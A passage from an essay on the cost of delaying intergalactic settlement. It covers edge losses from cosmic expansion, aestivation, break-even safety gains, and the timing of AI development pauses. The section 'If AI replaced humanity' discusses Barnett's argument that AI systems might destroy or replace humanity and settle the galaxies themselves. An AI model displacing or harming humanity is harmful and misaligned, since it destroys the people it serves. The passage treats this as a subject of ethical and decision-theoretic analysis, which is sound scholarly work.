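Some matter also ends up in black holes, where it may still supply energy but can no longer serve as building material. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this happens to 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, this is an eighth of a solar mass in five years, or about one part in 400 billion of the mass in its stars.

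Both figures depend on engineering that nobody has attempted. Ord says the black hole method has its own obstacles, and without something like it the civilisation would have to rely on starlight.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation interested in computation should gather its resources early and then leave them almost untouched for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the term for an animal's sleep through a hot season, and propose that it explains why we see no alien civilisations.

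The argument starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers can in principle avoid erasing anything during a calculation, but errors occur, and correcting them means erasing bits. Each unit of energy allows more corrections when the surroundings are colder.

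The coldest surroundings available without active cooling are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by faint radiation from the event horizon. A unit of energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. On these figures, the mass of the Earth used then would support more computation than the whole observable universe used today. Starting a little early would be pointless, because the computation per unit of energy grows exponentially and nearly all the gain comes at the end.

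The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. Near the temperature floor, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to compute at 10⁻⁸ degrees, because below that temperature quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling doesn't help. That reduces the gain to a few hundred million, and by their estimate the background gets that cold in around 270 billion years. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably near the lowest temperatures.

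If the computing won't start until the far future, it hardly matters when ships reach a galaxy, provided they arrive before then. After a million-year delay, ships would reach the 99th-percentile galaxy 310 million years later than they otherwise would, but still more than a trillion years before the computing starts.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the case for waiting. They argue that computation uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum, rather than energy. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, depends on the background temperature only if the disorder has to go into the background, as Sandberg and colleagues assume.

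The universe today has many places besides the background radiation to put the disorder from erased bits. Bennett and colleagues give the example of an ideal heat engine running between two bodies at different temperatures. The engine powers a machine that erases bits and moves their disorder into the colder body. It can run until the temperatures are equal, and the number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the two bodies were at the start. Nothing passes into the background radiation, so the civilisation loses nothing by doing this now.

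They agree that waiting would help in one situation, when all the matter the civilisation can reach is at a single temperature and it can exploit only the difference between that matter and the cooling background. It would then be a mistake to use each small drop in the background temperature as it comes, because the yield from a drop is proportional to the square of its size. If the civilisation acts twice as often, on drops half as large, each yields a quarter as much and the total halves. In the limit of acting continuously, it gets nothing. Saving everything for the end gives a yield proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg and colleagues say. But the civilisation could put off reaching this single-temperature state by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and using it as one more body to absorb disorder, for as long as it had matter left to build containers.

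The objection seems right about the present universe, whose hot stars and cold gas are nowhere near a single temperature. It is less conclusive about the distant future. Bennett and colleagues' model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation as space expands, and they warn that both their argument and the one they criticise could fail if only a limited number of photons can absorb the disorder.

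The disagreement affects the losses from delay less than it first appears to, because it is about when to use the resources, and both papers give reasons to take control of them early. Sandberg and colleagues want the civilisation to expand before it settles down to wait. Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling of the background is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that has already run down. In either case, a galaxy's usable resources are a fixed stock that shrinks only through losses nobody is there to prevent, such as starlight escaping into empty space. Bennett and colleagues don't estimate how fast negentropy is lost this way, so the figure of one part in 250 billion applies only if energy is the right measure.

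If energy can be stored, the loss from arriving late shrinks to this leakage. The total loss from delay stays the same, because it depends on how many galaxies the ships reach, and a year's delay still reduces that number by the yearly edge loss. Even this would overstate the loss for one kind of project Ord describes, in which distant galaxies have to send their results back to a single place. They would have to finish before expansion cut them off in about 150 billion years, while the background was still relatively warm. If Sandberg and colleagues are right about the advantage of cold, a billion such galaxies might add only about as much as one galaxy could compute by waiting 500 billion years, so losing a few at the edge would make almost no difference.

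## Trading delay for safety

A year's delay shrinks the reachable universe so little that a tiny improvement in safety is enough to justify it. But a civilisation can also die out while it waits, and that risk may be thousands of times larger than the share of the universe lost to the delay.

### Break-even gains

The expected value of the future is p × V, the chance of getting to expand multiplied by the value if that happens. A delay that loses a share s of the future reduces V to V(1 − s). Suppose the delay also raises the chance of success by a proportion g, from p to p(1 + g). The expected value is then

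p(1 + g) × V(1 − s),

which equals the original p × V when g = s/(1 − s). For delays of up to a million years, s is so small that g and s are practically equal. The break-even gain, meaning the proportional rise in the chance of success that exactly repays a delay, is therefore the same as the share of galaxies lost.

| Delay | Break-even gain in the chance of success, or in the value achieved per galaxy | Break-even gain in ship speed |
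|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 in 10 billion | 1 in 16.5 billion |
| One century | 1.8 in 100 million | 1 in 165 million |
| One million years | 1.8 in 10,000 | 1 in 16,500 |

Ord considers a year's delay worthwhile if it improves either the chance of reaching the launch date or what the civilisation accomplishes in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion. These gains add up, so a century's delay would more than make up for the galaxies lost if it raised the chance of success by 1 part in 100 million and the value achieved in each galaxy by another 1 part in 100 million.

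These gains are proportional, so how much a delay must reduce risk to break even depends on the starting odds. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what a civilisation could have achieved) at one in six over the next century. If that were the only risk, the chance of success would be five in six, and a century's delay would break even by lowering the risk by 1.5 in 100 million, which is about one part in 11 million of the original risk. A million-year delay would have to remove about one part in 1,100.

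Greater safety can justify only a limited delay, because the chance of success can't rise above 1. A civilisation could justify waiting at most 5.5 million years to remove a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000, or 5.5 years to remove a remaining risk of 1 in a billion.

### Bostrom's 10 million years

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than a delay of 10 million years. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a minute share of their useful life. If a galaxy is useful for a billion years and yields the same value each year, a 10-million-year delay loses 1% of the total. If it is useful for several billion years, a delay must be several times longer to lose 1%, which explains why he says "more than". His argument doesn't depend on galaxies becoming unreachable.

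Bostrom can leave out the outer shell because he considers only the Virgo Supercluster. By Ord's equations, a light-speed ship could leave as late as about 100 billion years from now and still reach the Virgo cluster, at the supercluster's center. Bostrom's figure is also cautious, since a galaxy with enough fuel for 150 billion years at today's brightness takes 1.5 billion years to radiate 1% of its light.

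For the reachable universe as a whole, the limit is about 55 million years, when the edge loss reaches 1%. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is fairly close, but only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different losses.

An extra percentage point in the chance of success also matters more to a civilisation whose prospects are poor. Raising the chance from 99% to 100% is a proportional gain of about 1%. Raising it from 50% to 51% is a gain of 2%, which offsets the loss at the edge from about 110 million years of delay. Raising it from 10% to 11% is a gain of 10%, which offsets the loss from about 520 million years.

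### Christiano's estimates

In the blog post *Astronomical waste*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reached a similar rate of loss without measuring the expansion of space. He argues that because the universe is at least 10 billion years old, a natural process that destroyed accessible value much faster than 1 part in 10 billion a year would have left little of it by now. Without evidence of such a process, we should expect to lose value no faster than about that rate.

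The measured edge loss is about twice as fast as Christiano's estimate, which is good agreement for an argument based on a single number. His method also covers slow natural losses that nobody has identified, but it can't rule out a loss that has only just begun, such as another civilisation expanding towards us.

In a later online discussion, Christiano gave a rough estimate that each year of delay loses a billionth of total value. That is five or six times the yearly loss at the edge of the reachable universe. Even at that rate, a 1% gain in the chance of success would make up for 10 million years of delay.

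### Risk during the wait

None of these figures includes the chance that the civilisation dies out before it leaves. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) sets limits on the part of that risk that comes from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. The longer record of the genus *Homo* brings the likely limit down to 1 in 870,000 a year.

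These are ceilings, so the true risk could be far lower, but nothing in the record shows that it is close to the yearly edge loss. The ceiling of 1 in 87,000 is about 63,000 times that loss, and the one of 1 in 870,000 is about 6,300 times.

| Delay | Share lost at the edge | Extinction risk at 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction risk at 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.000000018% | 0.00011% | 0.0011% |
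| One century | 0.0000018% | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| One million years | 0.018% | 68% | 99.999% |

With natural risk at the higher ceiling, the reduction in later risk needed to justify a century's delay rises from 1.8 in 100 million to about 1 in 870. The delay would still be well worth it if it lowered later risk by a full percentage point, but not if it lowered it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A million-year wait would be disastrous at either ceiling.

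The human record can't be used to estimate dangers that people have only recently created. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 1 in 550 a year, or 10 million times the yearly edge loss. It includes the danger of introducing new technologies as well as the danger of waiting, so it overstates the risk a pause would add. A review of Ord's book notes that someone more sceptical of such estimates might arrive at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is still 55,000 times the yearly edge loss.

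A risk counts against waiting only if earlier settlement would have removed it. An asteroid threatens one planet, so a civilisation could remove most of that danger by building self-sufficient settlements around a few nearby stars, then wait before setting out for other galaxies. Ord expects a civilisation spread over many independent settlements to be much harder to destroy, but he warns that wars and harmful ideologies could spread between settlements for as long as they stay in contact. Distance protects less against these dangers, so leaving Earth early wouldn't necessarily end them.

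*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) analyses the choice by separating state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as a civilisation stays in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk comes from leaving that condition and doesn't grow with time spent waiting. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord, described the practical difference as one between challenges to meet as fast as possible and challenges to manage sustainably.

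Binder's example of a transition is the launch of a superintelligent AI system, which could cause a catastrophe itself but could also protect humanity against other threats. Suppose the state risk is h per year, the transition risk is x, and safety work reduces x at a proportional rate of k per year. The chance of coming through is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by (1 − x). Waiting longer raises that chance as long as

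kx/(1 − x) > h.

The best time to act is when transition risk, x, has fallen to h/(h + k), where h is the annual state risk and k is the annual rate at which transition risk falls. In Binder's example, state risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk falls by 10% a year, so waiting is worthwhile only until transition risk is down to about 1%.

The model leaves out the galaxies lost at the edge, but adding 1.8 in 10 billion to h accounts for them. This works because a steady proportional loss of value affects the expected total exactly as an extra state risk of the same size would. The table applies this adjustment to a transition risk that starts at 10% and falls by about 10% a year.

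| State risk per year | Transition risk at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None, so only the edge loss counts | 1.8 in a billion | 178 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 91 years |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 68 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 23 years |

With no state risk, the best wait is still under two centuries, because by then safety work has removed nearly all the danger. If safety improved a hundred times more slowly and edge loss were the only reason not to wait, the best wait would be about 13,000 years. At that slower pace, a state risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would rule out waiting, since each year would add more danger than it removed. If the transition risk starts at 10%, safety work has to reduce it by at least 0.9% a year to justify any delay at that level of state risk.

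Even a delay that loses little of the reachable universe is a good precaution only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk during the pause itself. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival, or their own country's, face a higher state risk than humanity as a whole, and so have reason to act earlier, when the transition is more dangerous. This matters when rival groups can each act alone.

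### A long reflection before settlement

Some philosophers propose waiting in order to decide what the future should contain. Ord calls this the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* describes it as a long collective planning process that humanity would carry out before transforming the universe on a galactic scale. *Quotes about the long reflection* reproduces a statement by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, that suggests a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years. During this time people, possibly with improved mental abilities, would try to work out what is ultimately of value before making an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars.

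Spending 10,000 years on reflection would lose 1.8 parts in a million of the reachable galaxies, all at the far edge. The delay would make up for that loss if it improved what the civilisation achieved in each remaining galaxy by the same proportion. The potential gain is much larger, because settlers who left with a serious moral error might repeat it in billions of galaxies. A civilisation that discovered it had overlooked the suffering of minds it was creating, for instance, could improve its future by far more than a few parts in a million.

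How much this kind of gain matters depends on the range of likely futures. Bostrom's Maxipok principle gives priority to reducing existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this exclusive focus would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures fall in between, a civilisation can also gain a great deal by improving a future in which it would have survived anyway. Much of the case for a long reflection rests on such improvements.

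Reflection also takes time, which adds state risk. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is at its ceiling of 1 in 87,000, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years is 11%. At 1 in 870,000, it is about 1%. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about 1 in 80 million. Ord therefore places the reflection after humanity has secured its long-term potential. A reflection expected to improve the future by 1% would be worth a 10,000-year delay if the yearly risk were below about one in a million. The reflection might also take far less calendar time than the proposals suggest if much of the thinking could happen on fast computers.

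A greater danger may be that the pause never ends. Waiting another year loses so little at the edge that almost any further progress in ethics would seem to justify it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes two ways people could keep postponing a launch. They might weigh immediate dangers so heavily that they put it off each time the date arrives. Or each new generation of decision-makers might have its own reasons to wait a few more decades, even if every individual were consistent. Bostrom is writing about superintelligent AI, but either pattern could prevent a civilisation from ever leaving for other galaxies.

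A permanent pause would lose nearly everything expansion could have achieved. The expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a pause is as large as that from 5.5 million years of delay. A commitment to end reflection on a set date might therefore be worth more than the extra centuries of thought it ruled out, provided that later generations kept the commitment.

### If AI replaced humanity and expanded instead

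The argument so far has assumed that failure is worth roughly zero. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that this assumption fits an asteroid impact much better than a catastrophe caused by AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, and they might build their own civilisation and settle the galaxies that humans would otherwise have reached. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a terrible loss for the eight billion people alive today, but not necessarily an astronomical one.

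The strength of the objection depends on how good the replacement would be. Let u be the expected value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of a future that humanity survives to shape. Preventing the replacement then gains only 1 − u of the future's value, so a delay has to reduce the risk by at most s/(1 − u) to be worthwhile. If u is 0.9, lowering the risk of replacement by 1.8 in 10 million is enough to make up for the galaxies lost in a century's delay. If u is 0.999, a reduction of 1.8 in 100,000 is enough. The successors' future would have to be almost exactly as good as ours for the edge loss alone to outweigh the benefit of such a delay.

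Many people would put u much lower. If the successors were not conscious, they might build an impressive civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything, which Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce moral value. He adds that even someone who shares it must show that delay would permanently improve the world's course, rather than just postpone an inevitable transition to AI control. If the transition would happen anyway, on the same terms, delay would change neither p nor u and would have no long-run benefit.

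More generally, Barnett argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what housing rules will do within 30 years, and he thinks we should give little weight to forecasts that reach vastly further. If this uncertainty led us to expect human and AI futures to be equally good on average, u would be 1 and we would have no long-run reason to prevent replacement. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, tentatively expects AI successors with the wrong aims to produce less of what he values. He adds that if we can't predict even this, it is unclear how we could predict that a human future would be good, as Bostrom's argument assumes.

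Uncertainty on this scale also weakens the long-run case for speed. We can calculate how many galaxies we would lose by delaying a year, but the loss is bad only if the civilisation that reached them would have done more good than harm.

Barnett also doubts that delay would lower the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and corrected it in later versions. He sees the same pattern in AI models, which have become better at following users' wishes and safety rules. He expects that a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

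Learning through use requires somebody to survive the failure. After an aeroplane crash, engineers can study the wreckage and make the next version safer, but nobody could do that after a disaster that killed everyone. This learning also takes time. The commenter titotal replied to Barnett that people find it harder to adapt to a new technology when it changes very quickly, so even Barnett's own account gives some reason not to rush.

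Bostrom takes a position between the two. He expects safety work to advance fastest just after developers have built a powerful system and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. A pause between building and release might therefore improve safety much more than an equally long pause years earlier.

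He also describes ways a pause could increase risk. Development could move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and harder to control once AI development resumed. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept another when it was needed. These effects could easily outweigh a break-even gain of 1.8 in 10 billion, and nobody can estimate the effect of a real pause nearly that precisely. Because the break-even gain is so small, lost galaxies are a poor objection to a pause, but this is not evidence that a pause would work.

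### Counting only people alive now

Barnett's remaining objection is that people would die during the delay. He accepts that a one-year delay in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But he rejects a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because medical advances might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in that time.

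Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year and 620 million a decade. This is well below Barnett's total, and even rapid progress wouldn't prevent all of these deaths. But his two verdicts don't depend on the difference. Among eight billion people, a ten-point fall in the risk of extinction saves 800 million lives in expectation, about 13 times the number who would die in a year. A one-point fall saves 80 million, about an eighth of the number who would die in a decade.

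If AI could have prevented every death during the wait, a year's delay means that about 0.8% of everyone alive die who could have been saved. To break even for people alive today, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. That is more than 40 million times the reduction needed to offset the year's loss of reachable universe. Bostrom granted in 2003 that speed matters more on views centred on existing people, since they benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives while they are alive.

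His 2026 paper works out what such a view implies for the timing of superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence made ageing treatable and held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase expected lifespan if

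(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting can make the launch safer, the acceptable risk is much lower. Bostrom gives each person a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r, expected lifespan is greatest when the launch takes place at a risk of

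(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This closely resembles Binder's rule, with a person's own risk of death replacing humanity's risk of extinction. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. At the same rate of progress, the threshold in Binder's example for humanity as a whole is 1%.

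Other assumptions change the answer. Longer waits become more attractive if later years of life are valued less, because most of the extra life lies far in the future. A large improvement in quality of life after the launch favours going sooner. Old or seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it.

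In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) criticises the paper for leaving out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He doubts that most people would accept a large risk of imminent death for everyone in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks that anyone planning to take such a risk should first get a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

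Bostrom says that the calculation doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he postpones the analysis that counts possible future people. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that this analysis "might never get done".

Suppose someone cares about existing people for their own sake and gives a 1% loss for them the same weight as a 1% loss of the long-run future. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points. Almost all of that requirement comes from the people who would die during the year, and the three galaxies lost at the edge make no practical difference.

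## When the future has a fixed end date

We have assumed so far that the future ends when the stars die, trillions of years from now. If it ended sooner, each year of delay would be a larger share of the remaining time, but only if the end date stayed the same however late the civilisation started. If a later start moved the end back by the same amount, the civilisation would lose no time.

### Cutting the future into three pieces

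Ord works out both cases from his curve of value per year, v(t), whose area up to an end date, τ, is the total value V. He begins with an advancement, in which everything the civilisation was going to do happens earlier by a short time, δt. Three pieces of area are enough to find the effect:

- A is the first δt of the original future.
- B is everything from then until the original end date.
- C is what the civilisation would have done in the next δt if it had not ended.

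The original future is A + B. A civilisation that jumps ahead skips A. If the end date is fixed (exogenous, in Ord's terms), it lives through B and has time left over for C, so the change in value is

(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A.

Over a short time the curve hardly rises or falls, so A and C are close to rectangles. The area of A is about v₀δt, where v₀ is the value per year now, and the area of C is about v_τδt, where v_τ is the value per year at the end. The advancement therefore adds about (v_τ − v₀)δt to the total value. If the end date also comes earlier (endogenous, in Ord's terms), the civilisation never reaches C, leaving only B, and the advancement reduces the total value by about v₀δt.

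B cancels out, so the value of being ahead doesn't depend on the length of the future or the shape of the curve in the middle. Being a year ahead is worth the same amount to a civilisation that lasts a million years as to one that lasts a billion, if both end at the same value per year. Ord calculates that the rectangle approximation is accurate to within 5% for shifts of up to a year, as long as value changes by less than 5% a year.

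A delay reverses the signs, but it also leaves a gap at the start of the curve, and somebody has to decide what goes there. Ord fills the gap with a flat line at v₀, so the civilisation carries on at its present level while it waits. For a shift of d years, this gives:

| | Fixed end date | Moving end date |
|---|---|---|
| Start d years earlier | Gain (v_τ − v₀)d | Lose v₀d |
| Start d years later | Lose (v_τ − v₀)d | Gain v₀d |

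If the waiting years were worth nothing, a delay of length d would lose v_τd if the end date were fixed, and would change nothing if the end date moved back by the same amount. For a civilisation about to settle billions of galaxies, v₀ is so much smaller than v_τ that it hardly matters whether the waiting years are valued at v₀ or at nothing.

Some delays are temporary. If the civilisation catches up later, when it is producing v_e a year, the loss is about (v_e − v₀)d, whether or not the end date is fixed. Ord places Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* in this group, because earlier settlement would bring forward the civilisation's growth without changing when the stars fade.

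### A constant value until a fixed date

Suppose value per year jumps to a constant level when expansion begins and stays there until the end, T years from now, and that the waiting years are worth almost nothing by comparison. A delay of d years then loses d of the T years, a share of d/T. The second assumption is essential because if the waiting years were as good as the later ones, v_τ would equal v₀ and a delay would lose nothing.

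| Years left | Share lost to a 1-year delay | To a century | To a million years | Yearly loss compared with the edge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Everything | 550,000 times as large |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Everything | 5,500 times as large |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 times as large |
| 5.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 5,500 | Equal |
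| 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1,800 times smaller |

If the future lasts less than about 5.5 billion years, each year of delay loses a larger share of the total value through the year lost at the end than through the galaxies lost at the edge. If the future lasts much longer, the edge loss is larger, and the total loss stays close to 1 part in 5.5 billion per year of delay.

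In a short future the edge loss doesn't add to the loss in the table. Light-speed ships leaving today would cover about 4.6 billion light years of comoving distance in 5.5 billion years and reach about 2% of the reachable galaxies. They would not get near the outer shell before the end, so losing it would make no difference. They would still be spreading, and value would still be rising, when the end came, so a delay would lose more than d/T. In 10,000 years a ship couldn't cross the Milky Way, so the top row describes a civilisation that settles nearby stars at most.

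Even these larger losses are small beside plausible gains in safety. Ord finds that, for a civilisation that lasts a million years, moving everything forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. In another of his examples, near-term risk falls from 20% to 19%, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%. That gain would make up for a delay of about 12,000 years if the civilisation had a million years left, or about 120 years if it had 10,000 left, so even then a century's wait would be worthwhile.

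### What could end the future so early

Two of Ord's figures fall below the threshold of 5.5 billion years. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for 300,000. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Neither figure is a firm limit, since horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years, and people who moved to other stars could survive at least a thousand times longer than the Earth stays habitable.

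The Earth's limit also applies only to a civilisation that stays on Earth. Once it has settled other galaxies, a fixed end would have to destroy all of them, on a date the civilisation could not change. The faster expansion described earlier, with w at −1.1, would tear everything apart, but only after 110 billion years, 20 times the threshold. A collapse of the universe, which Schilling mentions as a remote possibility, would also destroy them all, but nobody can say when it would happen.

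A deadline on Earth therefore means that a civilisation loses little by delaying unless it misses the deadline, in which case it loses everything. If the planet becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, a civilisation that leaves a million years from now escapes just as completely as one that leaves today.

A steady risk of destruction can have the same effect as an early end date. If a civilisation always faced a 1 in a million chance of ending each year, it would last a million years on average, and a year's delay would lose about a millionth of its expected future. Such a risk would matter more than the edge loss only if it stayed above 1 in 5.5 billion a year even after the civilisation had spread between galaxies.

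### When the end moves with the start

Now suppose that a later start brings a later end. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a powerful technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. If all progress happens a year later, the discovery and the extinction do too. Ord compares bringing progress forward in such a world to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best music sooner but hears one song fewer. Likewise, a delay adds a song at the beginning.

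The delay takes nothing from the end of the future, and the civilisation gains d extra years at its present level. This gain is also tiny. Ord thinks the future could contain a billion centuries, each on average a billion times as valuable as the present one. On those figures, an extra century at today's level would add one part in a billion billion to the future's total value. The gain becomes a loss if v₀ is negative, as it would be for someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world today.

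Ord's formula leaves out the expansion of space, which continues even if the end date moves. Suppose an intergalactic civilisation always lasts the same number of years after its ships leave. If they leave a year later, they travel just as long, but the distances between galaxies have grown by 1 part in 14.4 billion. The density of galaxies has fallen by three times that proportion, so the ships reach fewer of them, by 1 part in 4.8 billion. For civilisations that last trillions of years, the loss settles at the usual 1 part in 5.5 billion. A year's delay with a moving end date therefore loses about 1 part in 5 billion, whether the civilisation lasts one billion years or 10 trillion. The large losses in the upper rows of the table occur only with a fixed end date.

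### Which endings are fixed

Ord counts the death of the Sun, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as fixed ends. His moving ends include nuclear war and other disasters of our own making, the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, and the premature exhaustion of resources. He finds both kinds very plausible and does not judge which is more likely.

He also explains why economists rarely raise the question. Their models usually let progress continue forever, so when they shift the curve to the left, there is always more curve to replace what they removed. They would have to decide how to treat the last year only if the future were finite. A totalitarian regime that permanently made life worse than it is today would also count as an ending, as extinction does, and the key question would be whether its starting date depended on progress.

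Ord's classification applies when all progress shifts earlier or later together. A civilisation could instead delay only its departure for other galaxies. If it continues its research during the delay, a fatal invention will arrive on the same date as before, so an end that Ord counts as moving becomes fixed. The delay pushes back the end only if expansion itself causes the end, or if the civilisation postpones its research too.

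Whether the end date is fixed can depend on the resource. Starlight runs out on a fixed schedule unless a civilisation interferes with the stars. But a civilisation that lives on stored energy lasts until the store is empty, so if it starts a million years later, it can also finish a million years later. Apart from energy that leaks away during the delay, it loses none of its supply in the galaxies it still reaches.

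### Uncertainty about the end

Someone who doesn't know which kind of end to expect can weigh one against the other. Let p be the chance that the end is fixed. An advancement of one year then gains v_τ − v₀ with probability p and loses v₀ with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(v_τ − v₀) − (1 − p)v₀ = pv_τ − v₀.

This is positive when p is greater than v₀/v_τ. In Ord's example, the final years are 10 times as good as present ones, so a chance of more than 10% that the end is fixed makes the advancement good in expectation and a delay bad. If the final years were a billion times as good, a chance of just over one in a billion would be enough. Ord considers this a promising way to defend the value of progress.

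However, it settles only the sign of the effect. Suppose p is 50%, final years are 10 times as good as present ones, and the civilisation spends nearly all of a million-year future at that higher level. A year's delay then loses 4v₀ in expectation. The whole future is worth 10 million times v₀, so the delay loses 1 part in 2.5 million of its value. Raising p to 100% would increase this only to about 1 part in 1.1 million.

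Uncertainty about the end date also makes the expected share lost to delay small. Suppose a civilisation has an even chance of lasting 10,000 years or 10 trillion, with a fixed end and the same value per year in both cases. A year's delay loses one year's value either way. The expected total is about 5 trillion years' worth, so the share lost is 1 in 5 trillion. Averaging the two shares would give 1 in 20,000, but that treats a ten-thousandth of a short future as equal in value to a ten-thousandth of a vast one.

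The possibility of an early end therefore matters much less than its probability suggests. If the future will last either 10 trillion years or a very short time, the year lost at the end exceeds the edge loss only when the chance of the long future is below about 1 in 1,800.

### When the end is a risk instead of a date

Most of the ends on Ord's list are risks with no known date. Two curves describe them. The survival curve gives the probability that the civilisation is still there at each time. The hazard curve gives the risk of catastrophe per year at each time, for a civilisation that has lasted that long. A delay can affect these curves in three ways, which Ord distinguishes in a footnote:

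- **The survival curve stays where it is.** The chance of lasting until any given date is the same as before. This corresponds to a fixed end date, and the delay uses up years that would have been more valuable after expansion.
- **The survival curve shifts to the right.** The civilisation gets through the waiting years safely and then faces the same future as before. This corresponds to a moving end date, and the delay gains v₀d.
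- **The hazard curve shifts to the right.** The civilisation faces the same later dangers, but it has to survive the waiting years first.

In this last case, let h be the yearly risk during the wait. The delay costs about hd of everything that was to follow, and adds d years at the present level, so the change in expected value is

v₀d − hdV.

Waiting is bad whenever h is greater than v₀/V, the present year's share of the whole future. If that share is one in a billion billion, almost any risk makes waiting bad. State risk, which builds up during the wait, can therefore make a delay harmful even when the delay also postpones all later danger. Ord also suggests splitting the hazard into a part tied to the calendar and a part tied to progress, and shifting only the second.

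In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study how the speed of technological progress affects this total risk. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. A sudden leap forward removes the risk from the levels it skips, while a standstill adds risk by extending the time spent at the current level.

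In their numerical example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and the civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A leap equivalent to 10 years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a 10-year standstill would lower it by about 0.6 points, which is millions of times larger than the share of galaxies lost at the edge in that time. They chose the hazard to match a much-cited figure from climate economics, so the example illustrates how the model works rather than estimating the real danger.

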